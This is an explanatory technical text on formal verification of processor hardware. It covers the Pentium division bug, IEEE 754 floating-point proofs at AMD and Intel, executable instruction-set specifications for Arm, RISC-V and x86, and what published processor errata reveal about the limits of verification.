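Long division requires a guess at each digit of the quotient. The Pentium looked up each guess in a table, using a method called SRT after its inventors, Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. SRT tolerates slightly wrong guesses because it allows negative digits. In decimal, someone dividing 58 by 20 might guess 3, which is too high and leaves 58 − 60 = −2. The next digit is then −1, and 3 − 0.1 gives the correct answer, 2.9.

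The Pentium divided in base 4 with the digits −2 to 2, so each step produced two bits of the quotient. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) describes how the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder selected the next digit from a table of 2,048 entries. Entries that no division should need contained 0. Five entries that some divisions did need also contained 0 instead of 2. A division that reached one of these five subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor. The later digits couldn't make up for this, because together they are worth at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit in the current position.

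In the best-known example, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned 1.33373907 instead of about 1.33382045. Most of the bug's errors were much smaller, and only about one in nine billion random divisions triggered it.

Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, said an error could happen every few days and stopped shipping its Pentium computers. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and thinks only one person noticed the bug in actual use, a mathematician computing reciprocals of prime numbers. But anyone who knew a bad pair of numbers could reproduce the error at home, which made it hard to dismiss. In December 1994 Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

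Intel blamed the bug on a script that left out five entries when it copied the table into the design. Shirriff reconstructed the table from the chip under a microscope and found 16 entries missing along its upper edge, 11 of which never cause an error. To save time, the circuit adds up only the leading bits of the remainder before it looks up a digit, so it may read the table one row too low. The designers had to adjust some of the table's boundaries for this, and Shirriff concludes that they moved one they should have left alone. Shirriff's explanation is more convincing, because a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the entries along one misplaced boundary.

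The two accounts of the bug call for different proofs. A proof about the division method on paper could have exposed a misplaced boundary, but not a faulty copy of a correct table. A proof about the table in the actual design would have caught both errors.

### One correct answer for every input

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand, which holds the digits, and an exponent. The standard, IEEE 754, requires each basic operation to behave "as if it first produced an intermediate result correct to infinite precision" and then rounded it. For a division of N by D with the result W, this becomes a short formula:

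r(W) = round(r(N) / r(D))

Here r turns a bit pattern into the number it represents. The formula has no terms for tables, steps or clock ticks, so it applies to any divider.

Suppose the significand has only four bits. The available numbers from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on in steps of 0.125. Both 13 (1.101 × 2³ in binary) and 11 (1.011 × 2³) fit this format, but their quotient, 1.1818…, doesn't. It lies between 1.125 and 1.25, slightly below the midpoint of 1.1875, so rounding to the nearest number gives 1.125. If a divider's internal result were 1.19, less than 1% too high, the divider would return 1.25 and violate the standard. The standard also has other rounding modes, and 1.25 is the correct answer in the mode that rounds up.

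We can check this result by multiplying instead of dividing. The midpoints on either side of 1.125 are 1.0625 and 1.1875, and 13 lies between 11 × 1.0625 = 11.6875 and 11 × 1.1875 = 13.0625, so 1.125 is correct. Early proofs relied on reformulations like this because some theorem provers had no real numbers. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, Russinoff (1998) could not state that a circuit returns the rounded square root of b, since most square roots are irrational. He proved instead that if ℓ² ≤ b ≤ h² for fractions ℓ and h, the circuit's result lies between the rounded ℓ and the rounded h. The two statements are equivalent because ℓ and h can be arbitrarily close together.

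Harrison, in *Floating-point verification*, an overview of his work at Intel, notes that widely accepted specifications are much easier to find for floating-point arithmetic than for some other targets of verification, but writing them still takes care. Kaivola and Kohatsu, in *Proof Engineering in the Large*, report that a theorem prover exposed a hole in Intel's formal definition of rounding that careful readers had missed for a long time. The formula also holds only when the inputs are in the range that the hardware handles, the neighbouring blocks follow their protocol, and the divider is in a normal internal state. No standard describes those conditions, so Kaivola and Kohatsu had to investigate the circuit to find them.

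### AMD's proofs

When the Pentium bug became public, AMD was developing a competing processor, the K5, which divided by running a short built-in program, or microcode, of 32 assignments. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, proved that this program returns the correctly rounded quotient for all ordinary inputs with a nonzero divisor. They used ACL2, a theorem prover whose logic is also a programming language, so engineers can run the same model they prove theorems about. Lynch had designed the algorithm, and the team expanded a proof written by hand into steps ACL2 could check.

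According to Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016), in *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2*, the team finished the proof in 1995, before AMD manufactured the K5. They found no bug in the division program. The proof assumed that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit worked, and AMD covered special values such as infinity by exhaustive testing. A similar analysis of the K5's square root did lead AMD to change the microcode, as Russinoff reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point*.

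AMD's later K7 processor divided directly in hardware, so Russinoff had to reason about individual bits. His proof for multiplication, division and square root took about 250 definitions and 3,000 intermediate theorems. His first attempts failed and revealed two design flaws that 80 million test cases had missed. That many random tests would have less than a 1% chance of hitting a flaw as rare as the Pentium's.

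Russinoff's model of the hardware came from a C program that AMD had written for early tests. If the model had differed from the RTL, the proof could have been valid and the chip still wrong. Moore and Heule (2017), in *Industrial Use of ACL2*, say that AMD compared its ACL2 model with the RTL on 100 million test cases before the proofs, so the case for the chip's correctness still depended partly on testing. *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT* presents machine-checked procedures that generate division tables more safely, and AMD later used the method in a processor code-named Steamroller.

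Smaller companies could do this work too. In 2007 Centaur, a maker of PC processors, challenged Hunt to verify a floating-point adder described in 33,700 lines of code. He and a graduate student needed about nine months, including building the tools, and found a bug in 80-bit addition that affected exactly one pair of numbers. By 2016 Centaur had three full-time verification engineers and reran all its proofs every night. Hunt and colleagues report that bugs introduced one day were found that night and fixed the next day.

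### Simulating with symbols

Intel wanted proofs about the RTL itself, which could change several times a week. Intel's main technique is symbolic simulation, which works like ordinary simulation except that a wire can carry a symbol instead of 0 or 1. For example, the carry of the full adder described earlier is (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ b)). If an engineer sets a to 1, b to the symbol x and c to the symbol y, the first term becomes x, the second becomes y, and the output is x ∨ y. This run covers four ordinary ones, because x and y can each be 0 or 1. With a symbol on every input bit of a 64-bit adder, one run covers all 2^128 input pairs.

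A wire can also carry X, the unknown value from ordinary simulation. If a and b are 0 and c is X, the carry is still 0, so the result holds for both values of c with almost no extra computation. But if a is 1 and b is 0, the carry is also X, and the engineer has to give c a symbol to learn how the carry depends on it.

If every register starts as X, meaning unknown, a successful proof holds whatever the circuit did before. This suits arithmetic units, which usually produce a result a fixed number of clock ticks after the inputs arrive. The tool only has to simulate those few ticks and doesn't need to explore the circuit's reachable states.

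Intel's tool is limited by the size of its expressions, which it stores as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). These grow exponentially on multipliers. Floating-point addition is manageable if the engineer splits it into cases and runs each one separately. Multiplication and division also have to be split into stages, and someone must then prove that the stages together produce the correct result.

### Joining the pieces with a theorem prover

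Kaivola and Kohatsu explain how this works for division, using a simple binary version of the method taught in school. Q is the quotient so far and R is the remainder. In each pass, the circuit compares R with the divisor D. If R is at least D, the next quotient bit q is 1 and the circuit subtracts D from R. Otherwise q is 0. The circuit then doubles R. For 13 divided by 11, the first four passes are:

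| Passes done (i) | New bit q | Q | R | Q × 11 + R / 2^i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 13 | 0 + 13 = 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.125 | 10 | 12.375 + 0.625 = 13 |

The last column always equals the number being divided. R also stays below 2D, so after i passes Q is within 2/2^i of the exact quotient. If both facts hold after every pass, the circuit divides correctly. But the first one multiplies Q by D, and BDDs can't handle that. Intel therefore split the proof:

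1. Symbolic simulation shows that one pass of the circuit changes Q to Q + q/2^i and R to 2(R − qD). This is easy for BDDs because q is a single bit.
2. The theorem prover shows by algebra that such a pass leaves the last column unchanged: (Q + q/2^i)D + 2(R − qD)/2^(i+1) = QD + R/2^i.
3. The theorem prover applies this result as many times as the circuit repeats the pass, which shows that the final Q is accurate enough.
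4. Symbolic simulation checks the rounding circuit, and the theorem prover combines everything into r(W) = round(r(N) / r(D)).

Checking a single pass of the division algorithm would have caught the Pentium bug. Soon after the bug came to light, researchers used binary decision diagrams (BDDs) to detect the faulty entries in the lookup table and generate a correct table.

The real Pentium 4 divider produced two bits per clock cycle, had over 7,000 storage elements and supported about twenty variants of division and square root. The proof for the first variant ran to about 15,000 lines, 85% of them for the theorem prover. Copying it for every variant would have produced 300,000 lines, so Kaivola and Kohatsu reorganised the proofs and covered all the variants in 45,000. They spent more time rewriting proofs than writing them. The project took two and a half person-years and found no errors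 in the original divider. Reusing the proofs on a follow-on design later revealed a few subtle errors in which parallel operations interfered with each other.

Intel's Itanium processors divided in software, using short sequences of multiplications and additions. Harrison verified many of these sequences with the theorem prover HOL Light, which has an extensive library of theorems about real numbers. While formalising a published theorem about such sequences, he and his colleagues noticed that one of its conditions was stricter than necessary, which let them design faster sequences.

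### Replacing tests with proof in the Core i7

In most of these projects, Intel added proofs to a full testing effort. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains why this often looked like a poor investment. Testing produces results sooner, so it finds most of the bugs and gets the credit. Formal verification then finds nothing new if the effort is small, and only a few rare bugs if it is thorough.

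Proving part of a component doesn't save much testing either. In coverage-driven testing, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and aim random inputs at each one, hoping to also hit situations they didn't think of. If they skip the parts already proved correct, they hit fewer of those unlisted situations. The team concluded that proof would save much effort only if it replaced this kind of testing for a whole component.

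They chose the execution cluster of the Core i7. A processor breaks each program instruction into simpler microinstructions, and this cluster does the computing for all of them. It handles more than 2,700 different microinstructions for integer and floating-point arithmetic, memory addresses and jumps. The engineers still simulated the early design to get it working and ran a moderate number of stress tests, but they dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

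They proved that every microinstruction produces the result its formal specification gives for the same inputs. Most of the proofs needed only direct symbolic simulation. Writing the specifications was a large part of the work. Intel's published manuals describe the instructions that programmers use, but many internal microinstructions have no counterpart there and little precise documentation. Even where the manuals leave a result undefined, the chip may have to match earlier chips because old software depends on their behavior.

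The team also had to prove that operations don't disturb each other, that results pass correctly from one operation to the next, and that registers change only when they should. This required a statement of roughly 800 parts about the cluster's internal state. It was that long because the design switches off unused clocks to save power, which meant the engineers couldn't assume that every register updates at every tick.

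Five to eight people worked on the project at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. That was comparable to a normal testing team for a cluster, perhaps slightly larger. They reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week. They also turned each assumption about the neighbouring clusters into a checker that ran during simulations of the full chip, which led them to correct many of the assumptions.

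Kaivola and colleagues don't give a total for the bugs they found, but they list the five they missed:

| Missed bug | Found in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing negative infinity signalled an event incorrectly | Silicon | The specification allowed any behaviour in this case |
| When two threads updated a setting at once, one update got lost | Silicon | The team hadn't yet verified this logic |
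| Some memory accesses reported the wrong kind of fault | Silicon | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| A flag for inexact results came on when the result was exact | Full-chip simulation | The specification and the RTL both came from an older project and missed an intended change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Full-chip simulation | The team hadn't yet verified this logic |

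None of these five errors is a wrong sum, product or quotient. Three came from an incorrect specification, and the team thinks an automatic comparison with the testers' reference model would probably have caught at least two of those three.

This cluster had three bugs in silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the processor. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the proofs. The other clusters do different work, such as scheduling and memory access, and Intel had been verifying the arithmetic in this one for several generations. The engineers were also evaluating their own project.

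They name four conditions for replacing tests with proof. The proofs must cover as large a component as the tests would, cover every aspect of it that the tests would, and connect to the simulations of the surrounding design. They must also give results quickly enough to keep up with a design that is still changing, which is the hardest condition for a team starting from nothing. The Core i7 team could reuse code and proof strategies from earlier projects, so it rarely had to solve a research problem on a product's schedule. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive formal verification of execution clusters as standard practice in virtually all Intel Core processor projects of the previous two decades.

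### What IEEE 754 leaves open

IEEE 754 specifies the results of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, but it doesn't require correctly rounded sines or logarithms. For those functions, Harrison proved that the error stays below a stated bound, and Intel had to choose the bound. The standard also leaves some details of special values to the designer. If both inputs are "not a number", for example, it doesn't specify which one the result should preserve. Two correct processors can therefore return different bits, and a specification has to allow for that.

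A larger gap concerns long sums. The standard defines each addition but not the order of the additions, which can change the total, so two circuits can both follow the standard and get different answers. With four-bit significands, for example, the next representable number after 16 is 18. Adding 1 to 16 gives 17, which is halfway between them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 16. Adding another 1 gives 16 again. But if the circuit adds the two 1s first, it gets 16 + 2 = 18.

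AI chips spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and every entry of the result is a sum of many products. NVIDIA's graphics processors do this in units called tensor cores. NVIDIA's documentation states that their "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified" (subnormal numbers are those closest to zero). *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) therefore bases a formal model of three generations of tensor cores on the hardware's behavior. The researchers used a solver to find inputs for which different possible designs would give different answers, and combined this with earlier experiments to build the model. Such a model can help programmers predict rounding errors, but it can't show that a tensor core is wrong, because any bug in the hardware would become part of the model.

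Number formats also vary. AI chips often use numbers of 8 bits or fewer to save memory and power. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists two competing proposals for common formats, alongside separate ones from Huawei, Tesla, NVIDIA and others. One of the two, P3109, comes from a working group of the IEEE, which publishes IEEE 754. The group had submitted a draft for approval by November 2026, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026).

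IEEE 754 defined its operations in English, so Russinoff and others had to translate the text into formulas. For P3109, the formal version comes first. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the P3109 group automatically generates the definitions of operations from formal specifications, so that every operation has a defined result for every input.

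Existing proofs don't automatically carry over to these formats. *FLoPS* (2026), which formalises P3109 in the theorem prover Lean, notes that most earlier work assumes a reasonably large number of significant bits, while P3109 allows as few as one. At one bit, some established properties of a standard method for splitting numbers fail.

Small number formats make some proofs unnecessary. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 combinations, so an engineer can test a multiplier on all of them in moments. But a unit that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products has 2^64 possible inputs, far too many to test them all.

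## How does an instruction set serve as the specification of a processor?

IEEE 754 defines only a few of the operations a processor performs. The processor's instruction-set architecture (ISA) covers every instruction that software can use, along with registers, interrupts and memory protection. It is a contract between hardware and software that leaves the internal design, called the microarchitecture, to each chip's designers. A microcontroller may carry out one instruction at a time while a server processor with the same ISA works on dozens at once and out of order, but the same program should get the same results on both.

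Most of the ISA exists before anyone starts work on a new chip, because the chip has to run existing software. The ISA's owner can also spread the cost of maintaining it over many chips. In *Defining interfaces between hardware and software*, a thesis on work at Arm, Reid (2019) notes that more than 15 other companies license Arm's architecture to design compatible processors. Manufacturers made 21.3 billion chips with Arm-compatible processors in 2017.

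New features are a partial exception. For its first 20 to 25 years, Arm usually wrote the specification after the hardware, to document what it had built. Reid says Arm now writes and tests specifications before implementation starts, because of the work described below.

### Making the manual executable

Arm's manuals describe each instruction in English and in pseudocode, a notation that looks like a program but was meant for human readers. Reid's *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* describes a five-year project to turn the pseudocode into something a computer could run. The project covered two versions of the architecture, v8-A for devices such as phones and v8-M for microcontrollers. Together their manuals had more than 6,000 pages, 1,570 instruction encodings and 50,000 lines of pseudocode.

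Reid worked out consistent rules for the notation from the existing examples and from discussions with Arm's architects. The result is the Architecture Specification Language (ASL). In simplified form, the central line for the instruction that compares two registers is:

```
(result, flags) = AddWithCarry(R[n], NOT(R[m]), '1');
```

Inverting every bit of a number and adding 1 gives its negative, so this line subtracts register m from register n. The flags record, among other things, whether the result was zero, so later instructions can use them to check whether the two registers were equal.

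Cleaning up the notation changed about 12% of the lines. Most of these errors would have caused problems for a program but not for a human reader. There were also more serious gaps. In some places a comment stood in for code, and replacing even a simple comment often revealed special cases. The basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English, in passages scattered across the manual. Control registers were the biggest unpleasant surprise. Most of their fields are constant or just store the last value written, but 68 of the 3,951 fields in v8-A do something else, such as count down at every tick, and their behaviour was subtle and easy to get wrong.

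### Testing the specification

Arm already had a suite of programs for testing whether a processor follows the architecture. The v8-A suite contained over 11,000 programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions in total, not counting tests of debugging and of several processors working together. Reid ran these programs on the specification as if it were a chip. At first the specification couldn't get through a reset. By 2016 it passed every test of individual instructions and at least 98% of the tests in each of the other areas.

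One failing test revealed a disagreement between the English text and the pseudocode. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and someone had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects said the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator. Reid concluded that Arm's real requirements had been spread across the manual, the tests, the simulator and the processors. Checking these against each other brought the requirements together in one place.

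The tests had gaps as well. One floating-point test produced the result +0 but never −0, so it missed a branch of the rounding code. Many of the microcontroller tests relied on behaviour that the architecture doesn't guarantee.

Tests are less useful for a new feature because nobody has written any for it yet. An executable specification also describes what the processor does but not what it must never do, so a new feature could break an old security rule without anyone noticing. To catch such mistakes, Reid took general rules from the English part of the v8-M manual and tried to prove that the ASL code obeys them.

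One of these rules concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops because it has met an error it can't report. The manual lists four ways out: a cold reset, a warm reset, entry to debug mode, or an interruption of higher priority. With the logical symbols spelled out, Reid's formal version is:

```
Fell(LockedUp) implies
    Called(TakeColdReset) or Called(TakeReset) or
    Rose(Halted) or Called(ExceptionEntry)
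```

`Rose` means that a value has just become true, `Fell` means that it has just become false, and `Called` means that the specification ran the named function. The rule fails if the 15,000 lines of ASL code allow a fifth way to exit.

In all, Reid wrote 38 invariants, which must hold at all times, and 23 other properties. They exposed twelve bugs in the formal text, which had already been through extensive testing, and nine issues in the English. In one bug, a processor configured without the security extension treated some memory accesses as secure, when it should have treated them all as non-secure. In another, the formal text passed a variable that meant "secure" to a function that expected "not secure". One English rule had been true of the previous version of the architecture, and nobody had updated it. Arm fixed all twelve bugs in the formal text. None had affected a processor, because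 the designers also had the English text and the test suite.

In *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid reports that the solver proved 33 of the invariants and 19 of the properties with the security extension enabled. Two properties failed for reasons he hadn't yet found, and the solver ran out of time on the rest. Each proof assumes that all the invariants held one step earlier, so the five unproved invariants leave the other results in doubt. Reid therefore presented the method as a way to find bugs rather than as a guarantee.

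### Checking one instruction in a pipeline

With a tested specification, Arm could check processors against it. Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, describe how. To check an ADD instruction, for example:

1. The processor starts with no instructions in progress. A bounded model checker then feeds it instructions and may choose any sequence up to a certain length.
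2. When an ADD is about to complete, extra verification code works out what the registers should look like to a programmer at that moment. Engineers call this code the abstraction function. Another piece of code, the follower, carries the ADD's bit pattern along the pipeline, because the processor itself discards it early on.
3. The specification computes the correct result from those register values.
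4. The abstraction function reads the registers again once the ADD has completed, and an assertion compares them with the specified result.

In simplified form, the assertion is:

```
add_completes |-> post.R[d] == pre.R[n] + pre.R[m]
```

Here `pre` and `post` are the states before and after the ADD, n and m are the registers it adds, and d is the register that receives the sum.

This short property can catch complicated bugs because the correct result depends only on the registers, while the processor's actual result may depend on everything else in the pipeline. A simple five-stage pipeline fetches an instruction, decodes it, executes it, accesses memory if necessary, and writes the result to a register. If an ADD needs the result of the instruction just before it, that result hasn't reached its register yet, so the processor forwards it directly from the later stage to the ADD.

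Suppose the forwarding logic only checks whether the previous instruction was supposed to write the register that the ADD needs. It forgets that some instructions take effect only if a condition holds. At the start, R1 contains 5 and R2 contains 2:

| Instruction | Correct processor | Faulty processor |
|---|---|---|
| Compare R6 with R7 | They differ | They differ |
| If they were equal, set R1 to 9 | R1 stays 5 | R1 stays 5, but the 9 is still in the pipeline |
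| ADD R4, R1, R2 | R4 = 5 + 2 = 7 | R4 = 9 + 2 = 11 |

When the ADD is about to complete, R1 contains 5, so the specification requires 7. The faulty processor writes 11, so the assertion fails. If a few unrelated instructions came before the ADD, the 9 would have left the pipeline and the sum would be correct. A test of the ADD by itself would therefore pass.

Nobody had to think of this sequence or write a specification for the conditional instruction. But the check takes its starting values from the processor. If the conditional instruction had wrongly stored 9 in R1, the ADD would correctly compute 11 from that value and pass its check, so the conditional instruction's own check has to catch the mistake.

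The real bug behind this example was in a processor with two pipelines, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had five instructions. One set the condition, two produced values and two used them. The team ran a model checker on about a dozen handwritten properties, and it found the sequence after two minutes. To find it in simulation, engineers would have had to suspect that particular forwarding path, and every processor has different forwarding paths.

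### Results on eight Arm processors

Writing properties by hand is practical for a dozen instructions but not for the 1,280 encodings of v8-A and its real-time variant. Arm therefore built a tool that translates the ASL specification into Verilog, which commercial model checkers accept. All of Arm's processors can share this translation, so for each new one engineers mainly have to write the abstraction function and the follower, usually around 2,500 lines of code. Writing them takes skill and a lot of help from the designers.

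Reid and colleagues used hand-written properties on three processors that were close to release, and the translated specification on five others, most of them at an earlier stage. The designs ranged from microcontrollers with three pipeline stages to processors that execute instructions out of order. The method found bugs in all eight:

| Area affected | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Floating-point and vector instructions | 25% |
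| Memory instructions | 21% |
| Branches | 21% |
| Integer instructions and basic pipeline control | 18% |
| Exceptions | 8% |
| System instructions | 7% |

The top two areas are surprising because the team didn't check the floating-point unit itself or the memory system itself. For floating-point results, one approach was to check only simple inputs such as 0, 1 and infinity, and another was to trust whatever the unit computed. Either is enough to catch a number that came from the wrong place or went to the wrong register, the kind of bug the team was looking for.

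Some of the bugs show why simulation struggles with this kind of logic. One processor could fuse certain pairs of neighbouring instructions into a single operation, but its decoder also allowed this for an instruction where it was unsafe. The existing tests confirmed that fusion happened when it should, but couldn't establish that it never happened otherwise. In an out-of-order processor, the method found a bug that appeared only when all the spare registers were in use. It found this bug before the design could load or store data, long before ordinary tests would have reached it.

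In the three trials, junior engineers did most of the work, supervised by formal verification experts. On the later projects, they found the first bugs within a few weeks. Reid and colleagues give percentages but not the number of bugs, and they didn't run a controlled comparison with simulation, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The trials are still good evidence that the method adds something to conventional testing, since those processors had already been heavily tested.

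The checks were also bounded, so a sequence of instructions longer than the bound might still fail. They didn't cover the unit that fetches instructions, the memory management unit or the mechanism for taking exceptions. The team verified for only some of the processors that instructions don't get lost, duplicated or reordered. Without that check, a processor that skipped every second instruction could pass, as long as it executed the others correctly.

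### RISC-V and x86

RISC-V is an open ISA that any company may implement. Its owner, the industry association RISC-V International, maintains an official model in Sail, a specification language developed at the University of Cambridge. According to the project page *sail riscv*, tools can turn a Sail specification into documentation, working emulators and definitions for theorem provers. The Cambridge group has also translated Arm's specification from ASL into Sail, and the translated model can boot Linux.

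RISC-V designers can also use a version of Arm's method, since Reid reports that the tool riscv-formal is an adaptation of ISA-Formal for their processors. But the official RISC-V model isn't yet as useful as Arm's specification for checking hardware. The Sail project still describes generating a SystemVerilog reference model for formal verification as work in progress, while Arm was already translating its own specification for this purpose by 2016.

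The x86 architecture, which most PCs use, had no official formal specification, so academics wrote one. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture*, formalised 3,155 instruction variants in eight person-months. They worked this quickly partly because an earlier project, Strata, had automatically worked out the meaning of about 60% of these instructions by running them on a processor and searching for equivalent sequences of simpler ones. Dasgupta and colleagues corrected and improved those results and wrote the remaining 40% by hand from Intel's manual, which is about 3,000 pages long. They first tried to extend the automatic method, but setting it up for a complex instruction took about as much effort as writing the definition by hand.

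Comparing the model with two Intel processors on more than 7,000 test inputs and 1,548 small programs exposed errors in the manual. For example, the manual implied that one shift instruction uses the lowest 100 bits of a register, but the hardware uses 128. Intel acknowledged the errors.

The model is "complete" only in a narrow sense, since it leaves out 336 outdated instructions, 35 for encryption and 210 for operating systems and for coordinating several processor cores. It is also less authoritative than Arm's, because Reid could ask the architects what they had intended and get the official text changed, while outsiders can only study the manual, experiment on chips and report what they find.

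x86 is harder to specify because it has two large manufacturers. Reid describes how Intel's and AMD's manuals differed on the SYSRET instruction, which returns from the operating system to an ordinary program. Because of this difference, the Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, had a security hole on Intel processors. Neither manual described everything that x86 chips might do.

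### The specifications in 2025 and 2026

Arm first published its specification in machine-readable form in April 2017, according to the slides of Reid's talk *Specifications* (2017). It now releases an open-source package as well, *AARCHMRS containing the JSON files for A-profile Architecture*, with new versions every three months from September 2025 to June 2026. The package contains less than the versions under Arm's own licence, and it omits all descriptive text and anything that isn't yet machine-readable. In October 2025 Arm published its first guide for readers of the specification's language, the *Architecture Specification Language (ASL) Readers' Guide* (2025).

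The architecture keeps growing. Arm (2025), for example, added instructions for the 6-bit numbers that some AI models use. A formal specification of an ISA therefore needs continual maintenance, and an outside group that writes its own soon falls behind.

The *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* lists January 2026 versions of RISC-V International's main documents. RISC-V International dates version 0.10 of the Sail model to February 2026 and calls the model the "Golden Model". The model's role may not be fully settled, since the agenda of the organization's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025) still included a survey about the golden reference model.

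Intel is now writing its own executable specification. Intel Labs' *Forthcoming language changes* (2025) says the team tried to stay compatible with Arm's ASL but gave up because Arm was changing the language to suit its own needs. Intel has designed a new language and already converted a large specification to it. Intel's preview website combines the new specification with data from the existing manual, which remains the official description for now.

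### What an instruction set leaves open

An ISA has to allow for chips that don't exist yet, so its designers deliberately leave some behaviour undefined. Arm's manual marks some instructions as UNPREDICTABLE. A processor that encounters one may do almost anything the program could have done by other means, but it may not hang or give the program extra privileges. In other cases, the manual marks a register's new value as UNKNOWN.

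The x86 manual leaves the parity flag undefined after one logical instruction. Dasgupta and colleagues found that one existing model of x86 set the flag to 0 while another left it unchanged. Either could match a particular chip, but a proof that relies on one may fail on another chip. Their model allows any value, so a proof based on it holds for every processor that follows the manual.

This freedom makes some rules hard to check. The v8-M manual requires one register field to become UNKNOWN on entry to lockup, but no single run can violate this, because even the old value is allowed. Arm also says that an UNKNOWN value must not reveal information the program isn't allowed to read. To test that, a tool has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret information, and Reid's tool checked one run at a time. He found it hard to define terms like UNKNOWN in a way that helps programmers,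 fits existing chips and leaves designers enough freedom.

Processor cores that share memory raise another problem. Suppose x and y are both 0. Core 1 sets x to 1 and then reads y, while core 2 sets y to 1 and then reads x. If the cores took turns, whichever read last would see a 1. But on real processors both can read 0, because each core may hold its write in a private buffer while it does the read. A specification that describes one instruction at a time on one core can't define which outcomes are allowed. That requires a separate memory model, which researchers have developed for Arm, x86 and RISC-V. The Arm specification that Reid tested and the x86 semantics by Dasgupta and colleagues both leave out the memory model.

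Finally, an ISA traditionally doesn't specify timing. A multiplier that takes three clock cycles and one that takes thirty can both be correct, which lets a company sell fast and cheap versions of the same processor. But an attacker may be able to infer secret data from how long an instruction takes. Arm therefore guarantees, from v8.4-A onwards, that the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on their data. ASL can't express this guarantee, and Reid called it a critical next step to find a formal way to specify such guarantees.

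## What do published processor errata show about the limits of formal verification?

Intel and AMD both use formal verification heavily, yet their processors reach customers with dozens of faults. The companies publish lists of these faults, called errata. No other public record shows so much of what both testing and proof missed. But the companies write the lists for people who build computers and operating systems, so the lists leave out most of what we would need to judge the verification.

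### What an errata list contains

AMD (2025) defines an erratum as "a deviation from the product's specification". Each entry in AMD's list describes the fault, its possible effect, any workaround, and whether AMD plans to fix it, and Intel's lists have a similar layout. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that manufacturers discover tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it.

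Intel once showed its errata only to computer makers and important software companies, under nondisclosure agreements. It began publishing them after customers criticised its secrecy over the Pentium division bug. In 1995 Gwennap reported in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that Intel had released a list of 30 problems in the Pentium Pro within days of the chip's launch. Intel's major competitors were still keeping their errata secret at the time.

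Recent lists are similar in length, although the chips are far more complex. Intel (2026) lists 37 errata for its Core Series 3 processors as of July 2026, and has no plans to fix 36 of them. AMD's July 2025 list for EPYC 9005 server processors with Zen 5c cores has 45, and AMD has no plans to fix 42 of them. A chip can therefore count as a first-silicon success and still have a long errata list.

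Most of these faults would not justify a new set of masks. Twenty-four of the 82 concern counters and traces that programmers use to measure or debug their software. In one, Intel's counters for the last-level cache count every event twice, and Intel suggests dividing the result by two. Some of the more serious faults make the whole system hang, and AMD describes the effect of several as "unpredictable system behavior".

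The errata lists omit many mistakes in the specification. Intel puts corrections to its specifications and manuals under separate headings and removes them once it has updated the document. If Intel resolves a mismatch between a chip and its manual by rewriting the manual, the mismatch may never count as an erratum.

Vendors can also remove errata from their published lists. Intel archives errata when it stops selling the affected version of a chip, and then provides them only on request. AMD deletes errata that it fixed in early versions, and may delete or renumber others that it has "reconsidered".

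The errata descriptions are often vague. Eight of AMD's 45 errata occur "under a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions", which AMD doesn't specify. Neither company explains what was wrong in the RTL, how it found the fault, or which verification methods it had used on that part of the chip.

### Trigger, context and effect

*RemembERR* (2022), a database of errata from ETH Zurich, splits each entry into triggers, contexts and effects. Triggers are the events that provoke the bug, contexts are the operating modes in which it appears, and effects are what someone could observe. AMD's erratum 1593 divides up neatly:

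| Part | Erratum 1593 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A core starts to enter a deep sleep state and aborts the attempt, under unspecified timing conditions |
| Context | Each core is running two threads at once |
| Effect | A watchdog timer, which detects that the processor has stopped making progress, runs out |

An engineer wouldn't need to know the timing conditions to write a property that excludes this bug. In simplified form, it could be:

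```
assert property (sleep_aborted |-> s_eventually instruction_done);
```

A model checker would search for the fatal timing automatically. But the model would have to include the core, both threads and the logic that controls the sleep states, which is probably too much for a full proof without heavy abstraction. If the team proved each of these blocks separately, each proof would rely on assumptions about the other blocks, and the bug could lie in one of those assumptions. It is unclear from the published entry whether AMD tried any of this.

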